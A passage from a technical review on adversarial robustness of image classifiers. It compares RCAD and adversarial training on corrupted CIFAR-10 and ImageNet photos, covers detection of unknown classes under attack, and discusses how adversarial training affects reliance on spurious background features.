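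Generating good examples doesn't protect a detector from attack without adversarial training. In two other tests, the same method without adversarial training had AUCs of 83.0 and 71.2 on unattacked pictures, and both fell to 0.0 under attack. Adversarial training raised the attacked scores to 37.8 and 29.0 but lowered the unattacked ones to 75.6 and 61.5. Detectors face much the same trade-off as classifiers. They also remain unreliable under attack, since an AUC below 50 means the detector usually rates attacked unfamiliar pictures as more familiar than known ones.

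Nobody seems to have tested how well RCAD detects unknown classes. Setlur and colleagues measured its accuracy. RCAD lowers confidence at points along the model's own gradients, and an image from an unknown class, such as a photo of a fire hydrant, may lie in a quite different direction.

### Noise, blur and fog

A corrupted photo still has a correct label, so low confidence is useful only if the classifier can refer the photo to a person. The usual test is CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photos altered with noise, blur, weather effects and digital changes at five levels of severity.

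Setlur and colleagues trained on unmodified CIFAR-10 photos, with the same settings as in their other experiments, and tested on CIFAR-10-C. RCAD was consistently more accurate than standard training. It gained around 25 points on some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise and glass blur, compared with 0.5 points on clean photos.

However, RCAD showed no systematic difference from ME-ADA, which trains on adversarial images with their original labels. The large gains therefore don't depend on lowering the model's confidence. Both methods train along directions that raise the loss, and that may be enough to produce the gains. RCAD's practical advantage is that it needs less compute.

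Adversarial training produces gains of a similar kind, but they vary greatly with the corruption and the budget. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compares a standard network with networks trained at several L∞ budgets. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

| Corruption | Standard | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 28.4 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 80.6 | 72.5 |
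| Glass blur | 34.1 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.8 | 69.8 |
| Defocus blur | 67.3 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| Snow | 62.4 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 70.9 |
| Brightness | 83.1 | 91.8 | 89.4 | 82.1 | 71.7 |
| Fog | 72.4 | 74.4 | 68.0 | 59.1 | 52.5 |
| Low contrast | 55.3 | 58.6 | 50.4 | 42.0 | 38.2 |

Training at 2/255 raises accuracy by 57 points on Gaussian noise and 45 on glass blur. These gains are larger than RCAD's, but the networks and baselines differ. The standard network here also looks weak, so the table probably overstates the gains. On brightened photos, which are close to ordinary ones, it scores almost nine points less than the network trained at 2/255.

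For every corruption in the table, accuracy is highest with a budget of 2/255 or 4/255 rather than the usual 8/255. Larger budgets lower accuracy on all of them, most clearly on fog and low contrast, where the network trained at 8/255 scores 13 points below the standard one.

A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences in colour. Suppose a cat's outline differs from the background by 30 brightness levels and fog cuts the contrast to a quarter. The outline now differs by 7.5 levels, less than the 8 levels an attacker was allowed to change during training, so the network has learned not to rely on it.

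Results from other studies match on fog and contrast but differ on the overall effect. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared adversarial training with adding Gaussian noise to the training photos. On CIFAR-10-C, added noise did better overall, but adversarial training did better on every kind of blur. Both did much worse than standard training on severe fog and contrast changes.

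*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reported a more favourable result for L2 adversarial training, which did better overall than the other methods. It improved on standard training in all four groups of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital), although it did worse on fog and contrast individually. The paper also found that networks trained with added noise had overfitted to its exact strength. A training scheme that reduced this overfitting raised their accuracy on corrupted photos from 80.5% to 85.0%, so comparisons with noise training depend heavily on how the developer adds the noise.

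The results are worse on larger photos. According to *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), L∞ adversarial training can strongly lower accuracy on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the test. Fog and contrast are again among the worst cases. Universal adversarial training, which uses one perturbation for many images, slightly raised accuracy on ImageNet-C.

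Part of the difference between the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results may come from clean accuracy. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compared standard ImageNet networks with twenty adversarially trained ones and found that accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant share of clean accuracy. Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.8% to 63.9%. If the share stays constant, the same training would lower an accuracy of 40% on corrupted photos to about 34%. On CIFAR-10, training with a small budget lowers clean accuracy by only a few points, so the gains on noise and blur can easily outweigh the loss.

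### Attacks on corrupted photos

A model that does well on corrupted photos and on attacked photos may still do poorly on photos that are both corrupted and attacked. OODRobustBench (Li et al., 2024) tests this combination. It measures accuracy and robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) on photos from shifted sources, including noisy and blurred ones.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) used this benchmark to test small networks trained to copy the predictions of larger robust ones. It also used attacks that only query the networks, in case the gradients were misleading.

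Setlur and colleagues tested RCAD on corruptions and attacks only separately, so nobody knows how it behaves when an attacker changes a photo that is already noisy. The one attack they used was also very weak.

### When the background changes

In many datasets, the background helps predict the label. For example, cows usually stand on grass, and trucks on roads. A model that uses such clues does well on new photos from the same source but may fail when an object appears against an unusual background. Researchers call the background a spurious feature and the object a core feature.

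Moayeri and colleagues showed that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. Their theory covers linear regression, where the largest possible squared error under attack is

(|y − θ · x| + ε · ‖θ‖)²

Here θ is the list of weights, and the norm that measures its size depends on the attack. The norm is the largest absolute weight for an L1 attack, the Euclidean length for an L2 attack and the sum of the absolute weights for an L∞ attack.

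A simplified case shows what this does. Suppose that the object feature and the background feature both equal the true answer y in every training example. A model can use the object alone or average the two, and its training error is zero either way. The table gives the distance that an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the prediction:

| Weights (object, background) | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
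|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Under L1 and L2 attacks, using the background makes the model's output harder to change, because the attacker has to split the perturbation budget between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses the background. Under L∞ attacks, the attacker can change both features by the full budget, so using the background brings no benefit.

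This changes if the background feature has a larger scale, say 3y. A model with weights (0, 1/3) still fits the training data perfectly, and an L∞ attacker can move its prediction by only a third as much. But if the background in a new photo has the opposite sign, this model predicts −y. The model that averages two equal features would predict 0, and the one that uses only the object would still be right.

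The theory assumes that the core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which fits backgrounds better than features such as colour. It also describes the ideal solution with unlimited data. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also tested the prediction on ImageNet ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, training each architecture at five L2 and five L∞ budgets.

One experiment on ImageNet-9 measured the gap in accuracy between objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. Nine of the ten L2 models and five of the ten L∞ models had a larger gap than models with standard training. For the ResNet-50 with the largest L2 budget, random backgrounds removed 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard network.

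Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures in which 95% of the training examples show water birds on water or land birds on land. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new final layer on these pictures. When the background didn't match the bird, accuracy fell more in all ten L2 models and six of the ten L∞ models than in the standard network.

They also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects taken in people's homes, against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than standard networks did, but about the same share on ImageNet-C. This fits the theory, because the noise and blur in ImageNet-C leave the link between object and background in place.

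ObjectNet is weaker evidence than the pasted backgrounds because it also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects. The adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on clean images. At the largest L2 budget, the ResNet-50 reaches 56.1%, compared with 75.8% after standard training. A standard network with equally low clean accuracy might also lose a larger share of its accuracy on ObjectNet.

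The L∞ results are mixed, and a few L∞ models relied on the background less than the standard network. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this reduction. The theory can explain why a model would ignore the background, but not why adversarial training would reduce a reliance that standard training had created.

Wang, Pan and Wang offer a partial explanation in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026). They consider how easily each feature separates the two classes. This separability is m = μ² for a feature with class means +μ and −μ and variance 1. They train one linear classifier, use it to perturb the training data and train a second classifier on the result.

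Suppose the object feature has a mean of 2 and the background a mean of 1, so their separabilities are 4 and 1. An L∞ attack of 0.5 lowers the means to 1.5 and 0.5, and the separabilities to 2.25 and 0.25. The background goes from a quarter as separable as the object to a ninth, so it is relatively less useful to the second classifier. If the background starts out as the more separable feature, the same attack makes it relatively more useful.

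Separability also determines how much harm a given reliance on the background does. Wang and colleagues use this formula for accuracy, with m₁ for the object, m₂ for the background and τ for the weight on the background:

½ · [1 + erf( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(2(m₁ + τ²m₂)) )]

The plus sign applies when the background matches the label, and the minus sign when it doesn't. With τ = 0.5, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, accuracy is 98% on matching pictures and 24% on mismatched ones. With m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 1, accuracy is 99% and 96%, respectively.

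Wang and colleagues found that L∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature either when its link to the label was only moderately strong or when the core feature was easy enough to learn. Ordinary adversarial training, which computes new attacks at every step, gave similar results. They used only synthetic data, so it is still unclear whether this explains the exceptions among the ImageNet networks.

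### Noise features and misleading backgrounds

Setlur and colleagues also use the word "spurious" for the features that RCAD should remove, but they mean noise features that match the label only by chance in a small sample. A background has a real connection with the label, which holds throughout the source of the training photos and breaks only when the source changes.

More data from the same source removes chance correlations with the label, but not correlations present in the source itself. Suppose each of 3,072 features is a coin flip. With 20 training photos, about 64 features will match the label in at least 15 photos by chance. With 2,000 photos, practically none will match it in at least 75% of the photos. But a background that goes with the right label in 95% of the source's photos will remain correlated with it however large the training set is.

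Unlearning a noise feature should raise clean accuracy, because the feature is useless on new photos, whereas unlearning a background usually lowers it, because most new photos from the same source have the expected background. The higher clean accuracy of RCAD is consistent with the removal of noise features, but it is not evidence that RCAD reduces reliance on backgrounds.

Accuracy under attack can be misleading in the same way. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 photos a slight red or green tint that usually matched their class, then trained networks on them without attacks. When the test photos had the same tints, networks trained with more reliable tints were more accurate under attack. A network can therefore become more robust by relying on a clue unrelated to the object.

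RCAD could make a model rely more or less on clues such as a photo's background. If the adversarial direction changes the background, RCAD would make the model less confident when a background is exaggerated, and the model might learn to rely on it less. If the direction contains mostly chance patterns, removing them could make the model rely on the background more. A test on Waterbirds would help show which effect occurs, but Setlur and colleagues used only CIFAR-10-C, where every photo keeps its original background.
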